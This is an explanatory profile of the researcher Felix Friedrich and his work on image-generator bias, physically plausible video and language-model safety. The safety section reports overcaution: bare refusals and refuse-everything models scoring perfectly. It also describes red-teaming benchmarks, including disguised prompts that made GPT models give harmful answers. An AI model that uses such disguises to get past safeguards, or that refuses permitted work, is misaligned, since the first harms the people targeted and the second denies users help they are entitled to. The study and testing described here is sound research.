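# Felix Friedrich: career and research on fair and safe generative AI

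## Education, career and collaborators

Felix Friedrich is a machine learning researcher who studies generative models, mostly for images and video, and how to keep their output fair and safe. He is a postdoctoral researcher in Montreal at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory. Before that he spent four years as a doctoral student at the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany, where he was first author of Fair Diffusion, a method for changing the demographic make-up of generated images without retraining the model.

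Friedrich lists on his website a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering from TU Dortmund (2014 to 2017) and a research internship on autonomous driving at IAV, in the Volkswagen Group. He then took two overlapping master's degrees at TU Darmstadt, one in autonomous systems (2018 to 2021, with honours) and one in computer science with a minor in psychology (2019 to 2021). In 2020 he went on an Erasmus exchange to Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. That summer he also supervised the first of six courses he helped to teach under Kristian Kersting, the Darmstadt professor who became his doctoral supervisor.

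From 2021 to 2025 he was a PhD student in Kersting's machine learning lab and a member of hessian.AI, the Hessian Center for Artificial Intelligence. In 2024 he also became co-lead of Lab1141, a collaboration between the German AI company Aleph Alpha and the university. He moved to Meta in 2025 and works there with Michal Drozdzal, Adriana Romero Soriano and Luke Zettlemoyer.

A TU Darmstadt staff page still online in April 2026 lists Friedrich as a current doctoral student and mentions neither Meta nor Lab1141, but the page is out of date, since its course list stops in winter 2023. On another staff page, online in October 2025, Friedrich told students that he was "graduating and leaving university" and could no longer supervise them. By January 2026 he had announced the move to Montreal on the lab's site, and at the end of May 2026 his own site still listed the Meta post as current. He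 gives the years he was a PhD student but no dissertation title, examiners or date of award. A postdoctoral post normally requires a finished doctorate, so he probably has one.

### Correcting models that learn shortcuts

Friedrich's early research was about classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, and what people can do when one gets the right answer for the wrong reason. This can happen when a classifier relies on a shortcut, a feature that happens to accompany the correct answer in the training data but doesn't make it correct. In 2023 he published *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behaviour*, which categorizes methods for dealing with this problem, in *Nature Machine Intelligence* with Wolfgang Stammer, Patrick Schramowski and Kersting.

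In hessian.AI's profile *Pragmatic AI for less bias and more fairness*, Friedrich gives the example of a system that has to tell wolves from dogs. It will probably answer "wolf" for an animal in a forest and "dog" for one in a domestic setting. This can happen when most wolves in the training photographs stand among trees and most dogs sit in living rooms. Training only pushes the model toward the correct label, and the background predicts that label almost as well as the animal does. Test photographs from the same collection have the same pattern, so the model's accuracy looks excellent. The fault shows only in photographs that break the pattern, such as one of a husky in the woods.

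Accuracy alone therefore cannot reveal a shortcut, and somebody has to check what the model bases its decision on. One common remedy is to show a person a map of the pixels that most influenced the decision. If the map highlights the trees, the person marks them as irrelevant, and further training penalises the model for relying on them. The person knows that a wolf indoors is still a wolf, which the model cannot learn from the photographs. Friedrich describes this aim on the lab's site as bringing the human into the loop, and he pursued a related idea with Stammer, Kersting and others in *Learning by Self-Explaining* (2024).

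The remedy requires a further round of training, which hardly matters for a small classifier. But few organisations can afford to train an image generator like those that became public in 2022, and most of Friedrich's later work changes how such a model behaves after its training has ended.

### How an image generator works

A text-to-image model generates an image from a written description, called a prompt. Most of the models in Friedrich's work are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove estimated noise step by step until an image remains.

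To train one, engineers take a real image $x_0$ and mix it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

$\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the proportions of image and noise. At $t=0$, $\alpha_t$ is 1 and $\sigma_t$ is 0, so the image is unchanged. At the last value of $t$, almost nothing but noise is left. The network receives the noisy version, usually with a caption, and learns to estimate the direction towards a more probable, cleaner image, which researchers call the score. After training on enough images, it can estimate the score for pictures that never existed, so it can start with pure noise and follow its estimates back to $t=0$. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt.

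During training, engineers adjust the model's internal parameters using a large dataset such as LAION-5B, the public collection of billions of captioned images used to train the widely used generator Stable Diffusion. At inference time, the model runs once for each picture, and its parameters don't change. Someone who dislikes the output can either go back to training with other data or leave the parameters alone and intervene while the model is generating the picture.

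Guidance is the usual way to do the latter. At each denoising step, the program adds a term to the model's estimate that pushes the picture toward or away from a described concept. *SEGA* (2023), short for semantic guidance, by Manuel Brack, Friedrich and colleagues, lets a user apply several such pushes to one picture, either to make subtle edits or to change its composition and style. Fair Diffusion applies the same kind of control to attributes such as perceived gender. The approach needs no new data or training, and the user can switch it off. It does need access to the denoising steps, which companies that offer their models only through an online interface do not normally give. It also cannot add anything that the model is unable to produce.

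### The Darmstadt group

Friedrich did nearly all of this work with the same group of co-authors. Kersting, the senior member, is usually the last author on Friedrich's Darmstadt papers, the position the field reserves for the supervisor. He heads the university's Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning lab and co-directs hessian.AI, according to AI Campus' *TU Darmstadt University* page. He also heads the Foundations of Systems AI department at DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. His interests extend well beyond images. TU Darmstadt reported in November 2025 that his group had joined SOOFI, a project to build an open European language model for industry.

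Patrick Schramowski was a doctoral student in the same lab from 2017 to 2023 and now leads a research group at DFKI. He describes his subject as the ethical implications of large models that learn from unlabelled data, particularly the knowledge hidden inside them. He was first author of *Safe Latent Diffusion*, which suppresses inappropriate content during denoising. Friedrich did not contribute to that paper, but Schramowski is an author of at least ten of the fourteen publications that Friedrich selects for his site, including the shortcut typology and LlavaGuard, a safeguard model for images. They have continued to publish together since Friedrich left for Canada. *SLR* (Helff, Omar, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026), which Schramowski and Kersting co-authored, presents a framework for testing and training language models on logical reasoning.

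Of Friedrich's collaborators, Brack does research closest to his. Brack works on controlling large generative models and co-wrote at least eight of the fourteen selected publications. Besides SEGA, these include *LEdits++*, for editing real photographs with text instructions, and *MultiFusion*, a generator that accepts prompts mixing images with text in several languages. Björn Deiseroth of Aleph Alpha also worked on *MultiFusion* in 2023, so Friedrich's contact with the company predates his post at Lab1141. Since 2025, Brack has been an applied research scientist at Adobe Firefly, Adobe's family of image generators, and he keeps an adjunct position at hessian.AI.

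Much of the joint work went into Brack's doctoral thesis, *Instructing Generative Image Models* (Brack, 2025), which covers SEGA, *MultiFusion*, *LEdits++* and both Safe and Fair Diffusion. He defended it on 7 April 2025 before Kersting and Björn Ommer. Readers looking for Friedrich's thesis in the university's repository can easily find this one instead, because the subjects are so similar.

Dominik Hintersdorf and Lukas Struppek came to image generators from computer security, and both hold doctorates from the Darmstadt lab. Hintersdorf, a senior researcher at DFKI, studies how deep learning systems can leak or endanger sensitive data. Struppek has since moved to FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, where he works on the robustness of the most capable language models. Both co-wrote SEGA. With Friedrich they also wrote *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*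 (2023), about characters that look alike but belong to different scripts.

Another joint paper from the same year, *Image Classifiers Leak Sensitive Attributes About Their Classes*, draws on the security background. It describes an attack on face recognition systems in which the attacker sees only the system's answers. Using a text-to-image model, the attacker can infer a person's hair colour, gender and racial appearance, although the system was not trained to label any of these. Models hardened against manipulated inputs leaked more of this information than ordinary ones.

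All five of these colleagues and the AI researcher Sasha Luccioni co-wrote the journal version of Fair Diffusion, *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness* (2025). Friedrich's site dates it to 2024, but the journal issue, volume 5, number 3 of *AI and Ethics*, is from 2025. He also has ties outside Darmstadt. His profile on Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share models and data, lists 29 papers and memberships in LAION, the association behind LAION-5B, and in Aurora-M, an open multilingual language model project.

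### Physically plausible video

At Meta, Friedrich still works on the inference stage, but now on the physics of generated video. Video generators produce attractive clips in which liquids, collisions and falling objects often behave impossibly. Much of the earlier work blamed training and tried to build more physics into it. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models*, suppose instead that a generator can often produce a plausible video but that ordinary sampling does not reliably find it. The paper lists Friedrich as one of three equal contributors after the first author, Jianhao Yuan. Drozdzal and Romero Soriano, who lead Friedrich's group, are the joint last authors.

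Their method, WMReward, uses a second model, VJEPA-2, to evaluate the first. VJEPA-2 is a latent world model, which compresses video into a numerical representation and predicts how that representation will continue. Because it predicts this representation rather than pixels, it can ignore texture and lighting and focus on how things move.

The procedure slides a window along the generated video and splits it into context and future, for example eight frames and the eight that follow. VJEPA-2 sees the context and predicts a representation $\hat z_k$ of the future frames. It then encodes the frames that the generator really produced, which gives $z_k$. The surprise is the average mismatch over all window positions $K$:

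$$\text{surprise}(x) = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K}\left(1 - \cos(\hat z_k, z_k)\right)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two representations point the same way, so a video that unfolds as predicted has a surprise near zero and gets a high reward.

The reward is used in two ways, separately and together. In best-of-N search, the generator makes N complete videos from different starting noise and the program keeps the least surprising. In guidance, the program estimates the finished video at each denoising step, computes how small changes to the frames would affect the reward, and adjusts the step to increase it. Formally, both methods replace the generator's distribution $p(x)$ with a tilted one, $p^*(x) \propto w(x)\,p(x)$, where the weight $w(x)$ grows with the reward. This makes videos with low surprise more likely, but neither method can produce a video to which the generator gives zero probability.

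The main test was PhysicsIQ, a benchmark that gives a generator the beginning of a real recording and compares its five-second continuation with the actual footage. Given three seconds of video, the open model MAGI-1 scored 55.22% by itself, the best previous result. With guidance alone it scored 55.02%. Best-of-N with 16 candidates raised the score to 60.34%, and the two methods together raised it to 62.0% in the authors' own evaluation, a gain of 6.78 points. In the PhysicsIQ challenge at the 2025 International Conference on Computer Vision, the official platform gave the combined method 62.64%, which won first place and was 7.42 points above the previous best.

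When the starting point was a single image, all scores were lower, but the pattern held. The score of OpenAI's Sora 2, whose online interface does not allow guidance, rose from 42.30% to 46.43% with search alone. The choice of judge mattered a great deal. When vision-language models, which answer questions about images, picked the most plausible of MAGI-1's continuations, the score was slightly lower than with no selection.

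Most of the improvement, then, comes from choosing among finished videos. Generating sixteen candidates takes sixteen times the computation of generating one. Guidance adds the last 1.66 points but multiplies the running time by about five again, so the full method needs roughly 79 times the baseline's computation.

Human viewers noticed a modest difference. On the PhysicsIQ videos, annotators who had a preference judged the WMReward version of MAGI-1 more physically plausible in 54.9% of cases and the ordinary version in 45.1%. Yuan and colleagues highlight an 11.4-point advantage, which is the overall gap for MAGI-1 on a second benchmark, VideoPhy, where videos are generated from text alone. It is the largest of the four overall gaps they measured; the smallest is 5.2 points.

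According to the automatic evaluator on VideoPhy, the method raised the share of MAGI-1's videos that respected physics from 25.0% to 33.1% but lowered the share that matched the prompt from 54.4% to 44.8%. VJEPA-2 does not receive the prompt, so a dull video in which little happens as requested can still earn a high reward. Human annotators, however, rated MAGI-1's prompt alignment about equal with and without the method, and saw only a small loss for the other generator tested. The researchers propose a reward that takes the prompt into account. They also found that VJEPA-2 models materials to a limited extent, especially their weight and friction. Early in denoising, the estimated video is so blurry that VJEPA-2's predictions may be unreliable.

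## Experiments on bias in image generation

Friedrich's best-known experiments measure how often women and men appear when someone asks an image generator for a person in a particular job. *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) audits Stable Diffusion 1.5 for this kind of bias and presents Fair Diffusion as a way to correct it. The journal version extends the tests to age groups and to three other generators.

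### The audit of Stable Diffusion 1.5

The team chose statistical parity as its standard of fairness, under which each group should appear equally often. For two genders, that means 50% each in every occupation. They allowed a deviation of four percentage points, so any share of women from 46% to 54% counts as fair. Other standards are possible. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, surveyed this literature and found that most papers adopt such targets without defending them, although equal shares don't account for how many women and men actually do the job.

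The training data, LAION-5B, has no labels for occupation or gender, so the team derived them. They used CLIP to score the images against sentences such as "A photo of the face of a firefighter" and kept those above a fixed similarity threshold. This gave 1.83 million images for about 150 occupations. They then used FairFace to label each face male or female. Stable Diffusion generated 250 images from each of the same sentences, 37,500 in total, and FairFace labelled those as well.

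Both tools can distort the result. FairFace has only two gender labels, so the audit cannot count non-binary people, and it may make more mistakes with some groups than with others. Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*, later compared FairFace's labels with human judgements of 250 generated faces and found 93.2% agreement. On about 2,000 photographs of people who had stated their gender, FairFace was right 97.3% of the time. CLIP is harder to check. If it associates firefighting with men, it will tend to miss photographs of women firefighters, and the dataset will look more male than it is. The team set the similarity threshold low to reduce this effect.

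In the dataset, women were more common in caregiving and the arts and less common in science and engineering. Of the 150 occupations, 86 leaned male and 64 leaned female. Only about 5%, including teachers, had almost no gender bias.

Friedrich and colleagues then compared the dataset with the generated images for each occupation. They counted the model as reflecting the dataset's bias if the shares of women in the two sets of images were within four percentage points of each other. For example, if 30% of the dataset's images for a job show women, the model reflects the bias at 28%, amplifies it at 12% and reduces it at 40%. By this rule, Stable Diffusion amplified the bias for 56% of occupations, reflected it for 22% and reduced it for 22%. The generated images were about as biased as the dataset for "coach" and less biased for "designer". For "aide", they fell outside the fair band on the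 opposite side from the dataset.

The average over all occupations lies inside the fair band because male-leaning and female-leaning jobs cancel out, which would have hidden most of the imbalance. The team therefore took the median of the two groups separately. In both, the generated images were further from balance than the dataset.

The amplification is common, but its cause is uncertain. Friedrich and colleagues say they cannot attribute it to one component. Part of it could also come from the comparison itself, because captions on the web sometimes mention a person's gender, while the test sentences never do. If the training data contains many women captioned "female firefighter" but few captioned just "firefighter", a model that reproduced that data perfectly would still generate few women for the prompt "firefighter".

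CLIP was one suspect, because Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder to turn the prompt into numbers. To test it, the team measured whether CLIP places pictures of men closer to pictures of, say, science than to pictures of the arts. For a picture $w$ and two sets of topic pictures $A$ and $B$, the association is

$$s(w,A,B)=\text{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\text{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The effect size $d$ is the average association for men minus the average for women, divided by the standard deviation over all the pictures of people. It was 0.63 for science against arts, 0.57 for engineering against caregiving and 0.58 for career against family. All three effects were statistically significant.

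When the team compared white men with Black women, the effect sizes rose to between 0.99 and 1.57, and they concluded that ethnicity amplifies the gender bias. The evidence for this is weak, because these tests used only three pictures of people per group, compared with 40 in the gender tests. Six pictures can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so such a test can hardly produce a p-value below 0.05, and the career test's p-value was 0.1. The evidence is also indirect, because the tests examined how CLIP encodes pictures, while Stable Diffusion uses only the half of CLIP that encodes text. The result is still relevant because CLIP's training aligns the two halves.

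### How Fair Diffusion steers an image

Fair Diffusion adds one term to the noise estimate at each step:

$$\bar\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_p,c_e)=\epsilon_\theta(z_t)+s_g\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_p)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)\big)+\gamma(z_t,c_e,s_e)$$

Here $z_t$ is the unfinished image, $c_p$ the encoded prompt and $\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$ the model's estimate without any text. The middle term, which is standard in image generators, multiplies the difference the prompt makes to the estimate by a strength $s_g$, pulling the image toward the prompt. The added last term, $\gamma$, does the same for further descriptions $c_e$, such as "female person", each with its own strength and direction $s_e$.

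The team took $\gamma$ from Brack's SEGA. For each extra description, the model makes another noise estimate, and the program subtracts the estimate made without text. A large difference in part of the image means the description matters there. SEGA applies only the largest differences and sets the rest to zero, so a face can change while the helmet and the background stay almost the same. Adding "female" to the prompt is simpler, but in the team's examples with firefighters it often changed the whole composition and sometimes failed to change the gender. SEGA is slower, though, because two extra descriptions raise the number of noise estimates per step from two to four.

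If a prompt contains a word in the program's lookup table, such as "firefighter", the program applies the instructions stored with that word, so the user doesn't have to change the prompt. Always pushing toward "female person" and away from "male person" would turn every firefighter into a woman, so the program reverses the direction for a random half of the images. It chooses the direction regardless of what the model would have produced unaided.

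To change the target, a user changes the probability. For 70% men and 30% women, the program pushes toward "male person" with probability 0.7. A user might want the images to match the actual workforce. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) gives US figures for 2025 in which 67.0% of chief executives and 58.3% of doctors are men, so a 70/30 split would be nearly right for chief executives but clearly wrong for doctors. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that the same setting can also make a stereotype worse.

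### How well it works

For 250 images of firefighters with a 50/50 gender target, the expected number of women is 125, and the fair range is 115 to 135. Fair Diffusion moved the share of women into the fair range for all six of the team's example occupations, including firefighters.

Chance alone could put many occupations outside the band, according to a calculation that is not in the paper. If every edit succeeded and FairFace never erred, the number of women would follow a binomial distribution with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{250\times0.5\times0.5}\approx7.9$. The probability of fewer than 115 or more than 135 women would be about 18%, so about 28 of the 150 occupations would miss the band. With 600 images per occupation, the probability would fall to about 5%. Alternating strictly between the two directions would avoid the problem.

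Fair Diffusion's reported success over all 150 occupations is based on the medians of the male-leaning and female-leaning groups, which both lie inside the band. Many individual occupations could still lie outside it, and Friedrich and colleagues say that variance remains for some of them. They suggest that this may come from the non-binary nature of gender, but random choice alone would produce much of it. They also found real failures, including "dishwasher", for which the model often generated the machine.

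Smith and colleagues argue that anyone who claims to have achieved fairness should state a tolerance and account for sampling error. They describe Fair Diffusion inconsistently, saying in one passage that it lacks a concrete acceptance band and listing it in another among the works that have a threshold. Fair Diffusion does have a band, but it doesn't account for sampling error.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 also strongly favours people who look 20 to 39 years old, and Fair Diffusion brought three age groups to about a third each. It also reduced gender bias in Stable Diffusion 2.1, DeepFloyd IF and Paella, which differ in how they generate an image. It was more sensitive to the wording of its instructions. The four other sets of instructions the team tried all reduced the bias, but none brought both medians into the band. Instructions that used "non-binary" or simply "gender" gave fragile results,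 so the two-gender limit affects the method as well as the measurement. Stable Diffusion had probably learned little about those words.

### The same job in nine languages

Fair Diffusion's main tests all used English prompts. In German, a user who asks for a "Doktor" is using the masculine form, which by convention is also the neutral one. To find out how much this matters, Friedrich and colleagues built MAGBIG, a benchmark they published at the 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. It covers 150 occupations and 20 adjectives in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. Native speakers checked the machine translations and changed about one in ten.

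Each occupation has a direct prompt, which names the job, and an indirect one, which describes it. For "accountant", the indirect prompt uses "a person who manages finances for others as a profession". The five languages with gendered nouns also have feminine prompts, and German has a version with the gender star, as in "Jurist\*in" for a lawyer of any gender. The team states a total of 3,630 prompts, but the parts it lists add up to 3,780: 2,880 direct, indirect and adjective prompts, 750 feminine ones and 150 with the star.

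The team tested five models: MultiFusion, AltDiffusion, MuLan, CogView4 and Lumina2. At 100 images per prompt, it counts more than 1.8 million images. The true number is probably lower, because this count assumes that every model ran every prompt. MultiFusion could not produce usable images for Korean or Chinese, and the team tested the three newest models on fewer languages.

The measure of bias is the mean absolute deviation from equal shares:

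$$\text{MAD}=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}|P(x)-0.5|$$

$P(x)$ is the share of one gender for prompt $x$, and $X$ is the set of prompts. If a model shows women in 90% of its images of nurses and 20% of its images of pilots, the deviations are 0.4 and 0.3, so the MAD is 0.35, out of a possible 0.5. Without the absolute value, the deviations would be +0.4 and −0.3, and their average of 0.05 would make the model look almost fair. The team again uses equal shares as the norm and says that other reference distributions are also valid. They argue that no single country's statistics would suit a model with users worldwide.

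With 100 images per prompt, even a fair coin would give a MAD of about 0.04. The team's random baseline is more lenient, at about 0.08, because it assumes twice the spread of a real coin. The models still scored substantially above this baseline for direct prompts in the languages they support. Bias also varied by language, but did not consistently follow grammatical gender. MultiFusion was much more biased in Spanish than in French, although both have gendered nouns. A model could appear fair in a language it had never learned because it did not follow the prompt and produced nearly random images.

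Indirect prompts, which used neutral wording, lowered the bias only slightly on average. It remained well above the baseline, and for MultiFusion in English and Spanish the change was not statistically significant. The images also matched the requested portrait less well, as measured by CLIP. Many showed someone at work against a detailed background instead of a face. To get 100 recognisable faces, MultiFusion needed a median of 122 attempts with indirect prompts and 109 with direct ones. Lumina2 needed 105 and 100, respectively.

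The gender star did slightly better than either kind of prompt, but mostly in one direction. It could turn a male lawyer into a female one, but usually not the reverse. This is probably because the model splits "Jurist\*in" into the masculine stem, the star and the feminine ending "in", and the star is so rare in training data that it has little effect. The model therefore treats the word much like "Juristin", a female lawyer.

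With explicitly feminine prompts, by contrast, nearly all the faces looked female. The models can generate a woman firefighter when asked, so the bias is in what they produce when the prompt leaves gender open. Fair Diffusion acts on that default. Friedrich and colleagues say it was substantially more effective on MAGBIG than neutral wording, but they give no figures.

### Other methods and newer models

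Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) object in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* that an occupation missing from the lookup table gets no correction, and they retrain the model instead. Their program generates a batch of images, estimates the gender of each face and works out the smallest set of changes that would bring the batch to the target gender balance. Training then pushes those faces toward their assigned gender and penalises other changes to the image.

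The researchers trained the model on 1,000 occupations and tested it on 50 others. The average gap between the two genders' shares fell from 0.67 to 0.23, roughly from an 84/16 split to 62/38. With only 60 images per occupation, even a perfectly balanced model would show a gap of about 0.10 by chance. Training for gender alone did not reduce racial bias, but training for gender and race together reduced both biases. The method can also target unequal shares. With a target of 25% older people, it produced 24.8%.

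This is good evidence that a correction can carry over to unlisted jobs. It doesn't show that retraining works better than Fair Diffusion, because Shen and colleagues' results table doesn't include Fair Diffusion. They also write that existing methods, including Fair Diffusion, offer no control over the distribution, although the Fair Diffusion preprint already describes the 70/30 setting.

*FairImagen* (Fu, Brown and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a comparison. Its method changes the encoded prompt before generation starts, removing the components that distinguish demographic groups. On a scale from 0 (only one gender) to 1 (equal shares), Stable Diffusion 3 scored 0.167 unaided, 0.292 with an added request to avoid gender bias, 0.560 with FairImagen and 0.732 with a rival method, FairPrompt. Fu and colleagues say that FairPrompt follows Friedrich's work, but it uses handwritten prompts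 for each group and leaves out the guidance term. Its score therefore supports the idea of assigning a group to each image but provides little evidence about SEGA.

FairPrompt scored higher, but it also produced women for prompts such as "a middle ages blacksmith", where FairImagen kept mostly men. Fair Diffusion would probably do the same if "blacksmith" were in its table, because it chooses a direction regardless of the rest of the prompt. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) describes a related fault in many corrected models, which produce a balanced set of doctors but struggle when a user explicitly asks for a male one.

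Other researchers have tried to do without the list of groups, or to limit side effects. *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) groups images of "a person" into clusters and uses them to balance the output, without demographic labels. This cut a measure of gender imbalance from 0.317 to 0.015 but worsened a standard image-quality score from 72.37 to 87.08 (lower is better). Two methods that rely on labels reached 0.024 and 0.028 without such a loss in quality. *LightFair* (2025) retrains the text encoder and reports that images for 16 prompts from real users, most of them unrelated to occupations, were almost identical before and after retraining.

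Newer image generators still need correction for bias. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) examines 8,000 images of 20 occupations from four generations of Stable Diffusion. It compares the share of women in the images with their share of each occupation in the US workforce, rather than with an assumed 50%. Women were under-represented by 20 to 46 percentage points on average, and the largest gaps were in occupations where the real workforce is close to balanced. The share of women also varied substantially across five phrasings of the same request, and this sensitivity to phrasing increased with each generation.

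## Work on testing and improving model safety

In 2024 Friedrich began to work on the safety of language models as well as image generators. "Safety" here means that a model doesn't help with crimes, encourage self-harm or produce hate speech. With colleagues, he has built tests for such behaviour, retrained a model to avoid it, trained a second model to detect it, and looked for ways to control it from inside the network.

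### ALERT, a safety test for language models

*ALERT* (Tedeschi et al., 2024) presents a red-teaming benchmark, a fixed set of prompts chosen to draw out unsafe answers. Simone Tedeschi of Sapienza University of Rome is the first author and Friedrich is the second. The benchmark has six main risk categories: hate speech, criminal planning, controlled substances, sexual content, self-harm and weapons. These are divided into 32 finer categories. Criminal planning, for example, includes tax evasion, theft and propaganda. A company in a country where cannabis is legal can leave out the cannabis category and recalculate the score.

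Most of the prompts come from a collection, published by Anthropic, of people's attempts to provoke an AI assistant. The team removed the harmless requests, sorted the rest by keyword and with a classifier, and used templates to add prompts to categories that had too few. This gave about 15,000 prompts. About 30,000 more disguise harmful requests to get past a model's safety training.

There are too many answers for people to read, so Meta's Llama Guard, a safeguard model, labels each one safe or unsafe. A tested model's score is the percentage of its answers labeled safe. The team calls a model safe if it scores 99% or more and highly unsafe if it scores below 90%.

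Of the ten models tested, Llama 2 scored 99.98%, GPT-4 99.18%, Mistral 75.45% and Alpaca 62.13%. Even GPT-4 did worse on cannabis, scoring 82%. The most effective kind of disguise led GPT-3.5 to give harmful answers in 14% of cases and GPT-4 in 8%. Newer models have since replaced all ten, so the ranking is now only of historical interest.

Every prompt in ALERT is a request for something harmful, so a model that refused to answer anything would score 100%. Tedeschi and colleagues point this out and recommend a separate test of helpfulness. They also noticed that the GPT models often refused without explanation, while Llama 2's responses usually described what was wrong with the request.

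The scores also depend on the tool used to judge the answers. Llama Guard is built on Llama 2, the model that scored highest, so the team repeated the scoring with Google's Perspective API and again found no harmful answers from Llama 2. But Perspective detects toxic language, and a polite answer can contain dangerous instructions. The judge's effect is clearer in the propaganda category, where Alpaca, the least safe model overall, scored 96% because this version of Llama Guard did not treat propaganda as a separate violation. With a newer judge, propaganda became one of the lowest-scoring categories.

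Other researchers soon used the benchmark. For example, *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety* (2024) used it to measure the effect of safety training, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. Because the benchmark is popular, developers may train their models on its public prompts, deliberately or not, which would make the scores a less reliable measure of how a model handles new prompts.

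### The same question in five languages

Friedrich led work on M-ALERT, a multilingual version of the English-language ALERT. It has 15,000 prompts in each of five languages: English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Three machine translation systems translated each prompt, and a program kept the version with the best estimated quality. Human reviewers rated a sample of the final translations 0.95 out of 1 on average. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of about 40 models on M-ALERT.

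The team examined ten models in detail, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, which their makers have since replaced. None reached 99% in all five languages. Google's small open model Gemma 2 came closest, while Aya-23, which was designed to be multilingual, scored 63% to 69%.

For most of the ten models, the overall score varied by only a few points between languages, but the gaps within single categories were much larger. On tax evasion, Llama 3 gave safe answers to every English prompt but to only 68% of the Italian ones. On propaganda, Llama 3.1 scored 97% in German and 55% in English. As with gender bias in MAGBIG, the pattern differed from model to model, and English was not reliably the safest language.

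In one example, the team asked Llama 3.1 for a fake news article about a politician. The model refused in German, but in English it wrote a spoof in which the politician calls himself a great connoisseur of burgers. The judge marked the spoof as unsafe. Many people would call it harmless, so a low propaganda score does not necessarily mean that a model produces dangerous disinformation.

The judge, Llama Guard 3, may also be stricter in some languages than in others. Averaged over the ten models, the propaganda score is about 61% in English and between 69% and 79% in the other four languages. The models may write propaganda more readily in English, but a judge that recognises it more easily in English would produce the same pattern. Friedrich and colleagues checked examples by hand and found the translations and verdicts accurate, but they still list the judge's errors among the benchmark's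 limits.

They also counted how often a model's answers to the same prompt received the same verdict in all five languages. The share was 97% for Gemma 2, 95% for GPT-4o, 89% for the reasoning model QwQ and 45% for Aya-23. Models choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse an English question once and comply when asked again. The team argues that one might expect 100% even from an unsafe model, which is therefore too strict. Asking every question twice in one language would show how much of the disagreement comes from chance.

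Safety training mattered much more than model size. The base version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters gave safe answers 69% of the time, compared with 99% for the version trained to follow instructions. Among models with such training, larger ones were not clearly safer.

### Safety tuning in Aurora-M

Friedrich worked on this kind of training himself for Aurora-M, an open language model with 15 billion parameters. Nakamura, Mishra and colleagues (*Aurora-M*, 2024) built it by training StarCoderPlus, a model mainly for programming, on a further 435 billion tokens (pieces of text) in English, Finnish, Hindi, Japanese, Vietnamese and code. Friedrich is the sixth of the paper's more than forty authors. According to TU Darmstadt's *Major step forward in AI research* (2024), he focused on the safety tuning.

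The Aurora-M team created about 5,000 pairs of risky requests and safe answers. They first had GPT-4 write the answers, but most were bare refusals, which would have taught Aurora-M to be unhelpful. So they had Aurora-M expand them into fuller replies, which volunteers from the team checked and edited.

To test the tuned model, they wrote 40 new English prompts and translated them into six other languages, for a total of 280. Four members of the team gave each answer −2 points if it was harmful, 1 if it was harmless but unhelpful and 2 if it was harmless and helpful. The final score is the total as a percentage of the maximum. A model that refuses everything gets 50%, and one that is helpful half the time and harmful half the time gets 0%. Unlike ALERT, this test scores a harmless, helpful answer higher than a refusal.

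The tuned model was considerably less harmful than the untuned one, both here and on existing safety tests. Although the safety examples were mostly in English, the model improved even in German, which was not one of the target languages. This suggests that safety training can carry over between languages, though the M-ALERT results suggest the transfer is often incomplete. The evidence from Aurora-M is limited because it used only 40 distinct questions and the raters were members of the team. Nakamura and colleagues saw room for improvement on cyberattacks, privacy and weapons of mass destruction.

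The team took its list of risks partly from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and named the examples the Biden-Harris Redteam Dataset. TU Darmstadt described the order as a reference for a "democratically legitimised standard" of safety. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. This had no practical effect on Aurora-M, because the team had followed the order voluntarily. For general-purpose models, the order required reporting only above $10^{26}$ training operations, and Aurora-M needed roughly $2\times10^{23}$. But the revocation shows how quickly a standard based on one government's policy can lose its official backing. Nakamura and colleagues had already acknowledged that their standard was centred on the United States and called for tests based on the laws of several countries.

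### LlavaGuard, an image judge that reads the policy

Friedrich began working on unsafe images before he worked on language models. In 2023 he, Brack, Schramowski and Kersting wrote a workshop paper, *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation*, about suppressing such images at inference time. The idea was to use what a generator has learned about inappropriate images to steer its output away from them.

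Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) trained a separate model, *LlavaGuard*, to judge finished images. Lukas Helff, Friedrich and Brack contributed equally to the paper, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. Older image filters usually apply a fixed definition of unsafe content, often just nudity, whereas LlavaGuard receives a written policy along with the image. The default policy has nine categories, such as violence, nudity, self-harm and animal cruelty, and lists what images in each category may and may not show. It can, for instance, forbid explicit nudity but allow medical illustrations.

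The verdict gives a rating of safe or unsafe, the category that fits best, and a short explanation that refers to the policy. If the user edits the policy to allow a category, an image that was rated unsafe only because of that category should now be rated safe.

A model could easily learn to ignore the policy and classify the image alone. To prevent this, the team added two kinds of training example. In one, they took an unsafe image, changed the policy to allow the category the image violated, and changed the correct answer to "safe". In the other, they allowed up to three unrelated categories and left the answer as "unsafe". The model can get both right only if it checks which category the policy allows. The dataset has 5,466 examples, and the team kept 824 of them for testing.

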